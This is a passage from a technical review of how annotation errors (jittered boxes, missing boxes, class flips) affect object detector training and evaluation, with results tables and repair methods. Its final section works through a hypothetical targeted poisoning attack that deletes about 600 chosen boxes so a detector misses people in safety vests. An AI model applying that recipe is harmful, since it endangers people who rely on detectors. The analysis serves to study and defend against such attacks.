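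Many newer detectors use the loss 1 − IoU, or a variant of it, instead of comparing coordinates. For a box shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, this loss is 2d/(1 + d). When d is small, the loss is nearly proportional to d, so it behaves like the absolute loss and the detector learns something close to the median. The loss grows more slowly as d increases. Its gradient for a label half a width away is only 44% as large as for one almost in place, which makes it more resistant to badly misplaced labels. It also depends only on relative errors, so a 10-pixel error on a large object gives the same loss as a 1-pixel error on an object a tenth of the size.

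In *Alpha-IoU*, He, Erfani and colleagues (2021) use the loss 1 − IoU^α and recommend α = 3. The slope with respect to IoU then has magnitude 3 × IoU², which is 2.43 at an IoU of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. Boxes that already match the prediction well therefore get more weight than those that match poorly, the reverse of what focal loss does in classification. He and colleagues report greater robustness to noisy boxes, as one would expect if most poor matches come from bad labels. The loss is still lowest when the prediction matches the drawn box exactly, so it can't remove a consistent bias either.

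### Jitter modelled on human error

Most experiments use an invented jitter rule, but Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Narrowing the Gap*, first measured how people draw boxes. They had annotators redraw about 90,000 boxes in 12,000 COCO training images and told them only that someone else should be able to find the right object from the box. The annotators could see which objects COCO had labeled, so the new annotations had almost the same missing boxes and wrong classes as the originals and differed mainly in placement.

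The errors relative to COCO's boxes were centred on zero and grew roughly in proportion to object size, and errors in a box's four edges were only weakly correlated. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated jitter by moving each edge independently by a Gaussian random amount. The standard deviation is γ times the object's width for the left and right edges, and γ times its height for the top and bottom edges. By a rough calculation, the moved boxes have an average IoU with the originals of 0.85 at γ = 0.05 and 0.73 at γ = 0.1.

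They then trained FCOS, which uses an IoU-based loss, and Faster R-CNN, which uses a coordinate-based loss. In the synthetic runs, they jittered every training box.

| Detector | Training boxes | AP with original boxes | AP with noisy boxes | Loss of AP50 | Loss of AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Synthetic, γ = 0.05 | 38.5 | 37.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| FCOS | Synthetic, γ = 0.1 | 38.5 | 33.5 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
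| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic, γ = 0.05 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic, γ = 0.1 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| FCOS | Human, 12,000 images | 22.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Human, 12,000 images | 23.3 | 21.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

AP75 falls two to five times as far as AP50 in every row, as expected from the geometry. The drops under synthetic noise are much larger than chance variation, since three repeated runs of FCOS varied by only about 0.2 points. The IoU-based loss gives no clear advantage. FCOS drops slightly less than Faster R-CNN at γ = 0.05 and slightly more at γ = 0.1, and the two detectors differ in many other ways.

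The jitter scales with object size, so it doesn't reduce accuracy more on small objects than on large ones. At γ = 0.1, FCOS loses 13% of its AP on both.

Two further results support the averaging argument. Throughout training, the detectors' predictions fitted the original boxes better than the jittered boxes they were trained on. Wang and colleagues also tried one-sided jitter at γ = 0.05, making either every box too large or every box too small. FCOS lost 3.9 points of AP with enlarged boxes and 4.4 with shrunken ones, compared with 1.4 with symmetric jitter. Yet by the same kind of calculation, the enlarged boxes overlap the originals slightly better than the symmetric ones do, with an average IoU of about 0.88.

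A detector that learned the average enlargement would draw each edge 3.5% too far out, giving an otherwise perfect prediction an IoU of 0.87. That prediction would fail COCO's thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 but easily pass 0.5, which is consistent with the measured drop in AP50 of less than a point. For the same average error, consistent mistakes reduce AP almost three times as much as random ones. This also matters for attacks that shrink boxes.

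For about the same annotation time, a larger set of roughly labeled images can train a better detector than a smaller set of carefully labeled ones. Rough annotation of 12,000 images took 364 hours, and careful annotation of 8,000 took 372. FCOS reached an AP of 21.2 when trained on the rough set and 19.8 when trained on the careful one.

Wang and colleagues also correct jittered boxes by averaging. They train a "teacher" detector on the noisy boxes, then take a weighted average of each drawn edge and the teacher's predictions for the same object. The drawn edge gets a weight of 1, and each prediction's weight depends on its class score and its overlap with the drawn box. If the drawn edge is at pixel 90 and two predictions put it at 100 and 102 with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the corrected edge is at about 96. A new detector then trains on the corrected boxes. At γ = 0.1, this raised AP on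 COCO's test images by 2.0 points for FCOS and 1.4 for Faster R-CNN, less than half of what each had lost to the jitter.

### Heavier jitter and two ways to repair it

Liu, Wang and colleagues used a harsher rule that later studies adopted. At jitter level r, it shifts each box's centre by up to r times the box's size and changes its width and height by up to the same fraction, both drawn uniformly. The edge positions then have a standard deviation of about 0.65r, so 20% jitter corresponds to γ = 0.13 and 40% to γ = 0.26.

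This conversion puts both sets of experiments on one scale. Faster R-CNN loses 5% of its COCO AP at γ = 0.05, 11% at 0.1, 20% at 0.13 and 73% at 0.26, so doubling the jitter from 0.13 to 0.26 nearly quadruples the loss. At the 40% level, AP75 falls from 40.9 to 3.3, while AP50 halves from 58.1 to 28.9.

Two kinds of jitter that leave boxes with similar average IoU can do different amounts of damage. The rule that moves whole boxes gives an average IoU of 0.46 on COCO at the 40% level, and the strongest jitter of Li and colleagues gives 0.45. Yet Faster R-CNN loses 34.7 points of AP50 on Pascal VOC under the whole-box rule and 18.9 under the jitter of Li and colleagues. Moving a whole box shifts opposite edges together, which probably makes a bad assignment more likely than moving each edge separately. Differences in training data may also contribute.

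Liu and colleagues repair the boxes with OA-MIL, a method that relies on the classifier's robustness. It uses multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a bag of candidates and training has to find the right one. Each bag holds all the proposals assigned to one object. The method picks the proposal with the highest class score x and averages it with the drawn box, weighting the proposal by x^7.5, capped at 0.85. A proposal with a score of 0.7 has a weight of 0.07, so the average stays close to the drawn box. At 0.9 the weight is 0.45, and at 0.99 it reaches the cap. The detector trains on the averaged box. The method also refines the proposals repeatedly, which adds better candidates to the bag.

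The class score can mislead this selection. In *Spatial Self-Distillation for Object Detection with Inaccurate Bounding Boxes*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that the best-scoring proposal may lie on a neighbouring object of the same class, cover only a distinctive part such as an animal's face, or merge with others into one box around a group. Their method, SSD-Det, samples proposals around the drawn box and moves them with a regressor trained on the jittered boxes. It then selects proposals by multiplying the class score by the predicted IoU with the object the box was drawn for.

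| Test | Jitter level | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | OA-MIL | SSD-Det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, AP50 (77.2 with clean boxes) | 10% | 76.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| | 20% | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| | 30% | 60.1 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| | 40% | 42.5 | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| COCO, AP (37.9 with clean boxes) | 20% | 30.4 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| | 40% | 10.3 | 18.6 | 27.6 |

At 40% jitter on COCO, SSD-Det recovers 63% of the lost AP and OA-MIL recovers 30%. SSD-Det recovers more because its repaired boxes are closer to the true ones. It raises the average IoU with the true boxes from 0.46 to 0.65, while OA-MIL only reaches 0.48. With OA-MIL, 15.1% of the repaired boxes drift to another object, compared with 1.5% for SSD-Det. Co-teaching gains only about a point at this level on either dataset, because it has few good boxes to select when every box is jittered.

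Wu and colleagues attribute their regressor's success to the more accurate boxes in the training set, which they say guide the others. The averaging argument is simpler. The regressor is trained with an absolute loss and the box errors are centred on zero, so it learns roughly the median position of each edge even if hardly any individual box is accurate.

If so, the method should work less well on consistent errors, and it does. A trained detector repeats its errors, and when one annotated COCO images, SSD-Det raised the average IoU of the boxes only from 0.45 to 0.48, although they started out about as inaccurate as the synthetic ones.

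Wu and colleagues also tested Sparse R-CNN and Deformable DETR, which pair each box with one prediction instead of applying an IoU threshold. At 40% jitter, Sparse R-CNN's AP fell from 45.0 to 6.0 and Deformable DETR's fell from 46.8 to 5.0, so fixed thresholds can't be the only cause of the drop.

Real annotation errors are usually much milder. In the first release of a wheat-head dataset, about 20% of the training boxes were inaccurate. Correcting them raised Faster R-CNN's validation score from 0.608 to 0.632, but its test score only from 0.509 to 0.511.

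Newer methods correct noisy boxes using outside information. *FMG-Det* gives each box and its centre point to Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, helps choose the outline that best matches the class name. FMG-Det then draws a tight box around that outline, unless this would move the original box too far, and the detector learns how to blend the two boxes. At 80% jitter on COCO, FMG-Det reached an AP of 15.7, compared with 1.5 for SSD-Det and 0.7 for ordinary training. With clean boxes on Pascal VOC, it scored 75.7, below the 77.3 of ordinary training, perhaps because the outlines don't always follow the annotators' conventions.

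Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, assume that tired annotators make errors of a typical size. Their loss compares each prediction with the drawn box, a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one, and uses the highest of the three IoUs. They report better accuracy for several detectors, including the small one-stage detector YOLOv11n. The loss is equally low at all three sizes, so it tolerates a consistent bias in the drawn boxes more than it corrects it. Looser targets may help most with tiny objects, where *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows* (2026) finds that strict localization objectives encourage detectors to overfit noisy boxes.

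### Errors in the test boxes

Jitter in test boxes affects the score without changing the detector, and it doesn't average out the way jitter in training boxes can. Average precision compares each prediction with one annotated box, so a perfect prediction counts as wrong if that box is far enough off.

Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured this effect on COCO by shifting each box predicted by Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, one pixel in a random direction. Moving a prediction one pixel to the left changes its IoU as much as moving the test box one pixel to the right, so the result also applies to errors in test boxes.

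| Score | Fall after a 1-pixel shift | Fall after a 2-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| COCO AP | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| AP50 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| AP75 | 9.6% | 25.4% |

A one-pixel shift lowered COCO AP by 23.1% on small objects but only 1.4% on large ones. Borji also used the test boxes as predictions, which would normally score 100%. Shifting them by one pixel lowered COCO AP by about 24%. A perfect detector can lose more AP because its boxes pass even the strictest IoU thresholds before the shift. On a 20-by-20-pixel object, for example, a one-pixel diagonal shift reduces IoU from 1 to 0.82, so the prediction passes only seven of COCO's ten thresholds.

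Real test boxes contain coordinate errors. *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors* (Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung) compared COCO's original boxes with corrected versions for five classes and found an average IoU of 0.89. The average was 0.80 for boxes under 32 pixels in both width and height, and 0.97 for boxes at least 96 pixels in both. Earlier comparisons between human annotators gave IoUs of 0.87 and 0.88.

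They used these figures to calculate upper and lower bounds on the scores that detectors would get with perfect test boxes. For AP50, the gap between the bounds averages 1.1 points for large objects, 3.4 for medium ones and 13.5 for small ones. For YOLOv10 X, which has a COCO AP of 54.4, the bounds are 44.3 and 63.0. These bounds are loose because they assume that annotation errors either raise every IoU or lower every IoU, when in reality the errors would raise some and lower others.

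Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung also dispute the assumption that human error grows in proportion to object size. If it did, small and large boxes would have the same average IoU, but in their data the averages clearly differ. Wang, Gao and colleagues found rough proportionality in their own annotations. The results may differ because Wang and Gao's annotators worked quickly, whereas COCO's were more careful. Another possible reason is that Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung discarded 42% of their matched pairs of boxes for having unusually large errors in pixels. If errors do grow with size, this filter removes mostly large objects' errors and makes the remaining ones look more uniform.

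Disagreement over test annotations also limits how high any detector can score. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) compared repeated annotations of the 1,203-class LVIS dataset and estimated a ceiling of 62.6 to 67.5 mAP. The best detectors were already at the upper end of that range. The estimate reflects missing boxes and wrong classes as well as misplaced edges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of jitter.

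Experiments on test boxes are a risky basis for estimating the harm from noisy training boxes, because random errors partly cancel during training but not during scoring. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds realistic errors to the test boxes of Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, and suggests that errors in training boxes could degrade real-world performance by similar amounts. For random errors, this may be an overestimate.

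The comparison can mislead in the opposite direction when errors are consistent. A benchmark can't reveal a mistake that its training and test boxes share, such as every box being drawn 5% too small, as with the logos labeled as apples.

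## Which detectors, datasets and training methods lose least

When each of the four errors affects 40% of COCO's boxes, Faster R-CNN's AP falls to 1.0, while DINO, a newer detector of the DETR family, still reaches 15.5. At high error rates, the choice of detector can therefore determine whether training works at all. The type of images and the training method also matter, but their effects are harder to isolate.

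### Six detectors on the same bad labels

Ryoo and colleagues trained six detectors on COCO with their mixture of flips, jitter, missing boxes and spurious boxes. In the table, OHEM is Faster R-CNN with online hard example mining. Each percentage in the header is the rate of each type of error, not their combined rate.

| Detector | Clean AP | AP at 20% | Points lost at 20% | Share lost at 20% | Share lost at 30% | Share lost at 40% |
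|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | 37.4 | 26.6 | 10.8 | 29% | 57% | 97% |
| OHEM (2016) | 37.7 | 25.3 | 12.4 | 33% | 65% | 99% |
| RetinaNet (2017) | 36.5 | 27.6 | 8.9 | 24% | 53% | 95% |
| FCOS (2019) | 36.5 | 29.7 | 6.8 | 19% | 36% | 75% |
| ATSS (2019) | 39.4 | 32.4 | 7.0 | 18% | 34% | 70% |
| DINO (2022) | 49.0 | 36.5 | 12.5 | 26% | 39% | 68% |

Ryoo and colleagues conclude that detectors have become more robust to bad labels as they have improved. The scores at 20% support this, since they rise with every newer design except OHEM, but the losses support it only partly. ATSS loses a much smaller share of its AP than Faster R-CNN, but DINO loses a larger share than RetinaNet at 20% and more points than any other detector. DINO loses the smallest share only at 40%, and its lead over ATSS there is small enough to be chance, since each score comes from one run.

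At the 20% rate, DINO loses 21% even at the lenient AP50 threshold, compared with 14% for ATSS, so less precise box placement doesn't fully explain its larger loss.

When choosing a detector for a badly labeled dataset, the score it reaches after training on those labels matters most, and DINO's is the highest at every error rate. Trained on the 20% mixture, DINO scores almost as well as Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's own labels. The number of points lost is more useful for deciding whether to pay for better labels. On these figures, removing the errors would gain 12.5 points for DINO but only 6.8 for FCOS.

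### Proposals, thresholds and hard examples

Ryoo and colleagues suggest that two-stage detectors suffer more because their first stage also learns from the bad labels. RetinaNet, which has no such stage, loses less than Faster R-CNN, but the gap is only five percentage points at 20% and almost zero at 10%. Two of the four errors, wrong class names and missing boxes, also barely affect the first stage, because it doesn't use class names and samples few of the anchors on an unlabeled object.

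Label assignment seems to matter more. RetinaNet and FCOS are both one-stage detectors with a clean AP of 36.5, but at 30% RetinaNet falls to 17.1 and FCOS only to 23.4. Faster R-CNN, OHEM and RetinaNet all drop below an AP of 2 at 40%, and all three use fixed IoU thresholds to compare candidates with boxes. FCOS accepts points inside the box, ATSS calculates a separate threshold for each box, and DINO pairs each box with one prediction. If an annotator draws a box 20% too far right and 20% too low, a perfectly placed candidate fails an IoU threshold of 0.5. But 64% of the points inside the drawn box are still on the object, so most of FCOS's positives would remain correct.

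The detectors also use different losses, so this pattern doesn't prove that thresholds cause the collapse. Detectors that avoid thresholds can also collapse. Deformable DETR, a relative of DINO, lost 89% of its AP when Wu, Chen and colleagues applied 40% jitter to every box.

The evidence against hard example mining is clearer, since OHEM differs from Faster R-CNN in little else. OHEM scores 0.3 points higher than Faster R-CNN with clean labels, but 1.3 points lower at 20% noise and 3.1 lower at 30%. The TIDE analysis at 20% noise also fits the idea that mining picks out wrong labels. Removing detections of background would raise AP50 by 8.4 points for OHEM and 7.2 for Faster R-CNN, and adding the missed objects would raise it by 11.7 and 9.7 points, respectively.

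Ryoo and colleagues also infer from TIDE error analysis that anchors help a detector place boxes under noise but weaken its classification. Correcting badly placed predictions would add 6.4 points for RetinaNet, which uses anchors, and 7.8 for FCOS, which doesn't, while correcting wrong classes would add 6.5 and 5.6. This comparison covers only the 20% mixture, and the two detectors may differ in the same way when the labels are clean.

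Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that two-stage detectors are more fragile. They trained FCOS and Faster R-CNN on AI-TOD-v2.0, a dataset of tiny objects, with a mixture of class flips and jitter in the labels.

| Level of both errors | AP50 of FCOS | AP50 of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| 10% | 33.0 | 43.7 |
| 20% | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| 30% | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| 40% | 12.7 | 12.8 |

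Faster R-CNN starts ten points ahead but loses that lead by 30% noise. Both detectors used RFLA, an assignment rule that gives tiny objects enough positive samples, so a difference in assignment is less likely to explain the result here than on COCO. It could still be the explanation, because RFLA normally replaces only the first-stage assignment rule in Faster R-CNN and keeps the second stage's IoU threshold.

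### The network underneath

A detector's backbone turns pixels into features, which the rest of the detector uses to find objects. Ryoo and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with each of four backbones on the same mixtures of errors, up to 20%.

| Backbone | Clean AP | AP at 20% | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 26.6 | 10.8 | 29% |
| Deformable convolution (DCNv2) | 41.4 | 27.4 | 14.0 | 34% |
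| Swin Transformer | 41.2 | 32.2 | 9.0 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 43.0 | 34.8 | 8.2 | 19% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt reduces the share of accuracy lost about as much as replacing Faster R-CNN with ATSS does. A two-stage detector with fixed thresholds can therefore be fairly robust, at least up to 20% label noise.

DCNv2 and Swin score almost the same when trained on clean labels but differ by 4.8 points when trained on noisy ones. An ordinary convolution samples the image on a fixed grid, while DCNv2 learns where to sample from the training data. Ryoo and colleagues suggest that bad labels corrupt these learned positions, and the DCNv2 version does mistake background for objects more often than the others. They attribute Swin's robustness to its use of context from across the image.

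ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and loses even less than Swin, so Swin's design can't be the only source of robustness. Newer backbones also tend to have better pretraining on large image collections, which may protect their features from bad boxes. Separating the effects of design and pretraining would require an experiment with the same pretraining for all four backbones.

### Small objects, small datasets and crowded images

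Michielsen repeated the Pascal VOC experiments with YOLOv8 on two other datasets. VisDrone contains drone photographs of street scenes with many small pedestrians and vehicles, and the other contains brain scans with boxes that mark tumors. The results on both of these datasets come from single runs.

| | Pascal VOC | VisDrone | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17,125 | 7,019 | 1,116 |
| Boxes | 40,138 | 381,964 | 1,166 |
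| Boxes per image | 2.3 | 54 | 1.0 |
| Loss from missing boxes | 15% at a rate of 50% | 30% at 50% | 10% at 10%, then erratic |
| Loss from small spurious boxes | no trend | about 5% from 10% onwards | 19% at 20%, then stable |
| Loss from jitter | 10% at 40% | 35% at 50% | 35% at 40% |
| Loss from class flips | 12% at 50% | 12% at 20%, then stable | 38% at 50% |

Michielsen concludes that errors do more harm in small datasets and on small objects, but advises caution because each result comes from a single run. The three datasets also differ in several ways at once, so the cause of each loss is hard to identify.

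The brain scan results support the link between smaller datasets and larger losses. The training set had only about 840 scans, so the detector had few correct examples to outweigh each error. Pascal VOC's "person" class fits the same pattern, since it lost the most boxes to random deletion but remained one of the most robust classes. Size can't explain every difference, though, because VisDrone has more than nine times as many boxes as Pascal VOC and detectors trained on it still lose more accuracy.

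The number of classes probably matters too. The brain-scan dataset has only two, "positive" and "negative", so every random flip swaps one for the other. At a rate of 50%, the labels no longer distinguish the classes, whereas in Pascal VOC the correct class is still far more common than any of the 19 others. Random spurious boxes are also spread over two classes instead of 20. Both effects would make the brain-scan dataset more sensitive even if it were large.

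VisDrone's large loss from jitter is weak evidence about object size, because Michielsen's unusually strong jitter probably moved many boxes in the drone photographs completely off their objects. Such a box acts as both a missing box and a spurious one, which would explain why jitter at 50% does only slightly more damage than deletion at 50%.

AI-TOD-v2.0 is a better test of object size. Zhu and colleagues trained FCOS on it with each type of error separately, at rates of up to 60%. At the 60% rate, missing or spurious boxes lowered the mAP by less than two points from a clean score of 15.8, a loss of less than 13%. YOLOv8 lost 30% on VisDrone with half of the boxes missing, so small objects don't always make missing boxes more harmful.

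Jitter is much more damaging on AI-TOD-v2.0, where a level of 30% in every box removes nearly half of the mAP. Jitter is proportional to object size on both this dataset and Pascal VOC, but Faster R-CNN still loses more of its AP50 on AI-TOD-v2.0. At a level of 20%, it loses 13% on AI-TOD-v2.0 and 8% on Pascal VOC. At 40%, it loses 66% and 45%, respectively.

Results within AI-TOD-v2.0 suggest that object size isn't the direct cause of this difference. With 20% jitter, FCOS lost 30% of its AP on "very tiny" objects, 25% on "tiny" ones, 32% on "small" ones and 27% on "medium" ones. These losses don't shrink steadily as objects get larger, as they should if small size itself made proportional jitter worse. Other features of the dataset, such as low detail or the scarcity of some classes, may explain the larger losses. Errors of a fixed number of pixels are still worse for tiny objects.

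Zhu and colleagues could also measure the effect of some real errors, because AI-TOD-v2.0 relabels the images of an earlier dataset more carefully. FCOS scored 14.8 when trained on the old labels and 15.8 on the new ones. Simulated jitter at 20% had a larger effect, lowering the score to 11.4.

The effect of crowded images is the least certain. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues report that one-stage detectors are more robust than two-stage ones in scenes with more objects. Their real traffic images average 7.2 objects, their chest X-rays 5.4 and their simulated traffic scenes 1.4. One-stage YOLOv3 had the highest superclass-aware score on the real traffic images, but Faster R-CNN had the highest on the X-rays at every error rate. YOLOv3 also led on the real traffic images when the labels were clean, with an mAP of 43.5 compared with 34.6 for Faster R-CNN. The comparison may therefore show which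 detector suits each dataset more than which one tolerates bad labels. A direct test would vary only the number of objects per image.

### Co-teaching, box by box

The most successful training method for mixed errors in these studies is the version of co-teaching that Chadwick and Newman designed for detectors. It works because neural networks learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so for a while the wrong labels produce the larger losses. The method trains two copies of SSD with different starting weights:

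1. Both networks process the same batch of images and calculate their losses.
2. Each network ranks three kinds of loss separately: classification of positives, classification of background, and box regression.
3. It drops the largest losses in each ranking. The share dropped starts at zero and rises over the first 50 passes through the data to the estimated noise rate.
4. Each network then updates its weights using only the examples that the other network kept.

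Exchanging the selections makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes. The separate rankings keep both networks from discarding all the positives as apparent errors and learning to predict only background, which could happen with a single ranking.

The original form of co-teaching keeps or drops whole images, which works poorly for detection. If an image has five boxes and each has a 50% chance of being wrong, all five are correct in only about 3% of such images. Dropping individual boxes instead keeps the good ones in the other 97%.

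Dropping individual boxes instead of whole images also brings the number dropped closer to the number that are bad in each batch. Suppose half of all images are bad and the method always drops two from a batch of four. Some batches contain three or four bad images, so even with a perfect ranking, the bad images left in average 9% of the batch. If the method instead drops ten of the 20 boxes in the same batch, the figure is about 4%, because the share of bad boxes varies less from batch to batch.

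Chadwick and Newman compared both forms with ordinary training on KITTI. The combined errors are jitter, spurious boxes and missing boxes, but not class flips. The score with clean labels is 0.629.

| Errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching by image | Co-teaching by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class flips, 25% of images | 0.506 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
| Class flips, 50% of images | 0.385 | 0.342 | 0.456 |
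| Combined errors, 25% | 0.457 | 0.527 | 0.666 |
| Combined errors, 50% | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.605 |

With combined errors at 50%, the object-based method recovers 92% of the lost AP. It can stop the network from learning that an unlabeled car is background, although it can't restore the missing box. Preventing this mistake probably helps SSD a great deal, because SSD trains on the background candidates with the highest losses, which are likely to include unlabeled cars.

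The 92% may overstate the recovery. At 25%, co-teaching scored higher than ordinary training on clean labels, so it may improve the detector for reasons unrelated to the errors. A run of co-teaching on clean labels would have measured this improvement. The results also come from single runs on one class.

Label flips at a 50% rate are much harder to repair, because half of the images have the same wrong class on every box. Neither label is more common, so a large training loss no longer indicates which label is wrong. The object-based method recovers only 29% of the lost performance, and the image-based method makes the detector worse.

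### Co-teaching on labels from other models

Chadwick and Newman also tried the method on 17,553 driving images that an existing detector had labeled, with help from a zoom camera. On a small set of hand-labeled test images, object-based co-teaching raised AP from 0.302 to 0.327, a much smaller gain than on KITTI. The difference may come from repeated labeling mistakes, which co-teaching struggles to filter out.

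Bhaskar and colleagues had larger gains with labels from OWLv2, the text-prompted model, on three driving datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, AP50 | Co-teaching by image | Co-teaching by object | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 31.1 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 90.3 |
| BDD100K | 32.1 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 51.9 |
| ACDC (bad weather) | 20.1 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 |

Object-based co-teaching closes 26% of the gap to human labels on KITTI, 56% on BDD100K and 76% on ACDC. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since the co-taught networks trained for 300 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 200. The results also depend heavily on which losses determine the selection. Ranking by box and classification losses together gave 46.6 on KITTI, while ranking by classification loss alone gave 4.5.

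This version filters only positives, so it cannot restore objects that OWLv2 missed or remove them from the background examples. Adding some human labels helps more. With human labels for 10% of the training data, the KITTI score rose from 46.6 to 58.0, and with 25% it reached 77.8.

### Other remedies under mixed errors

Ryoo and colleagues tested two published methods, SoftTeacher and OA-MIL, on their COCO mixture. SoftTeacher comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled images. It uses a teacher and a student network, much like Calibrated Teacher, the remedy for missing boxes. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed OA-MIL to correct jittered boxes.

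| Rate of each error | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | SoftTeacher | OA-MIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.7 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| 10% | 33.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 29.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 |
| 20% | 26.6 | 29.0 | 24.7 |

SoftTeacher recovers 2.4 points at 20%, or 22% of the points lost. Ryoo and colleagues chose it because its predicted boxes could replace missing ones, so they did not intend it to correct the other three errors.

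OA-MIL lowers the score at every rate. It moves each box towards the region with the highest score for the labeled class, which is unreliable when the label is wrong. But wrong classes can't fully explain a loss of 1.5 points at 5%, since few boxes are mislabeled at that rate. The method's settings may also be too aggressive for data in which most boxes are accurate. Even with 10% jitter and no other noise, OA-MIL lowered AP50 on AI-TOD-v2.0 from 44.0 to 42.7. Zhu and colleagues think its reliance on confidence favors larger objects.

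DN-TOD uses changes in the detector's confidence during training. Confidence tends to rise steadily for correctly labeled examples, while it stays low and fluctuates for wrongly labeled ones. DN-TOD gives more weight to positives with rising confidence and blends each annotated box with the detector's earlier predictions. It also keeps a running record of how often the detector confuses each pair of classes, which it uses to discard examples whose class labels are probably wrong without discarding all the rare classes.

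DN-TOD raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 33.0 to 38.1 with the 20% mixture of label flips and box jitter, but by only 0.5 points with clean labels, so most of the gain comes from handling the errors. It raised FCOS's AP50 by 2.9 points with the 20% mixture and 3.2 with clean labels, so it made FCOS a better detector in general but no more tolerant of bad labels.

Ensembles combine the outputs of several detectors without changing how each is trained. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and two versions of YOLOv3 on the same faulty boxes and kept only the detections that a majority agreed on. The ensemble's superclass-aware score was on average 34% higher than its members' scores, but that average includes the weaker members. On the simulated traffic scenes, Faster R-CNN alone did better than the ensemble.

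Voting works best when the detectors make different mistakes. If each of three detectors has an independent 10% chance of a particular false detection, at least two will make it only 2.8% of the time. But if all three have learned from the same labels that a logo is an apple, voting won't correct the mistake. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues tested each type of error separately, so the ensemble's performance on mixtures is unknown. Running three detectors may also take more time and memory than a car has available.

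### Newer detectors

No published experiment appears to have injected all four errors into the training boxes of the most recent YOLO models, RT-DETR (a fast detector of the DETR family) or open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects named in a text prompt. YOLOv8 and DINO are the closest substitutes. Robustness studies of open-vocabulary detectors usually don't test errors in the training boxes. For example, *Robust Onion* (2026) and *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) degrade the images with effects such as blur or bad weather but leave the training boxes unchanged.

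The re-annotation of KITTI by Penquitt and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They scored detectors trained on the original labels, which omit many distant and hard-to-see objects, against both the original and the new labels. The study also included open-vocabulary detectors, which had not been trained on KITTI.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI | AP on original labels | AP on new labels |
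|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | no | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | no | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | no | 9.3 | 9.6 |

RT-DETR leads Faster R-CNN by 13 points on the original labels, but the two are almost equal on the new ones. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary relative of DINO, goes from far behind all three trained detectors to 12 points ahead of the best of them. Most likely, the trained detectors learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left out, and a newer architecture did not prevent this. The new labels also contain many more difficult objects, which would lower any detector's score, but Grounding DINO's score rose on the same images.

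## Why chosen errors need fewer boxes than random ones

An attacker who wants the detector to fail on a single kind of object needs far fewer bad boxes than one who wants to lower accuracy everywhere, because all the errors can be put on that kind of object. Random errors do so little harm per box that lowering accuracy everywhere takes an enormous number of them.

### Three goals for an attacker

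Research on image and text classifiers sorts attacks by goal. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes availability attacks, which lower overall accuracy, from targeted attacks, such as backdoors, which change the output for chosen inputs and keep accuracy high elsewhere to avoid being noticed. Subpopulation attacks lie between the two. Jagielski and Severi (2020) introduced them in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They make a classifier fail on a naturally occurring group of inputs without adding a trigger to those inputs.

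For a detector, the corresponding goals are to lower overall mAP, to harm one class (such as bicycles), or to change the output only on a narrow kind of image (such as people in orange safety vests). The random-noise experiments measure how mAP falls as errors spread evenly over the dataset, so they are directly relevant only to the first goal. An attacker with either of the other two has no reason to spread errors evenly.

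### Six hundred boxes or half a million

The example below is hypothetical and uses a dataset the size of COCO. The 2017 edition of COCO has 118,287 training images, according to the dataset catalog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The number of training boxes can be estimated by scaling up from two validation sets. The 5,000 validation images that Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated originally had 36,781 boxes, which implies about 870,000 training boxes. The dataset page dbcollection's *COCO* lists 291,875 annotations for the 40,504 validation images of the 2014 edition, which implies about 852,000. The example uses 860,000, a round figure between the two estimates.

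Suppose 1,000 of these boxes mark people in orange safety vests, whom a network can easily tell from other people. An attacker wants a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 to miss them. The label-frequency principle implies that the detector's score for someone in a vest is roughly the share of such people who have a box. Deleting 600 boxes lowers that score to about 0.4, so the detector stops reporting people in vests.

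Random deletion has to remove 60% of all boxes, or 516,000, to remove about 600 of the vest boxes. An attacker who picks the boxes needs to delete only those 600, or 0.07% of the total. They lie in at most 600 images, or 0.5% of the training set, so the poisoning rate is up to seven times higher when counted in images.
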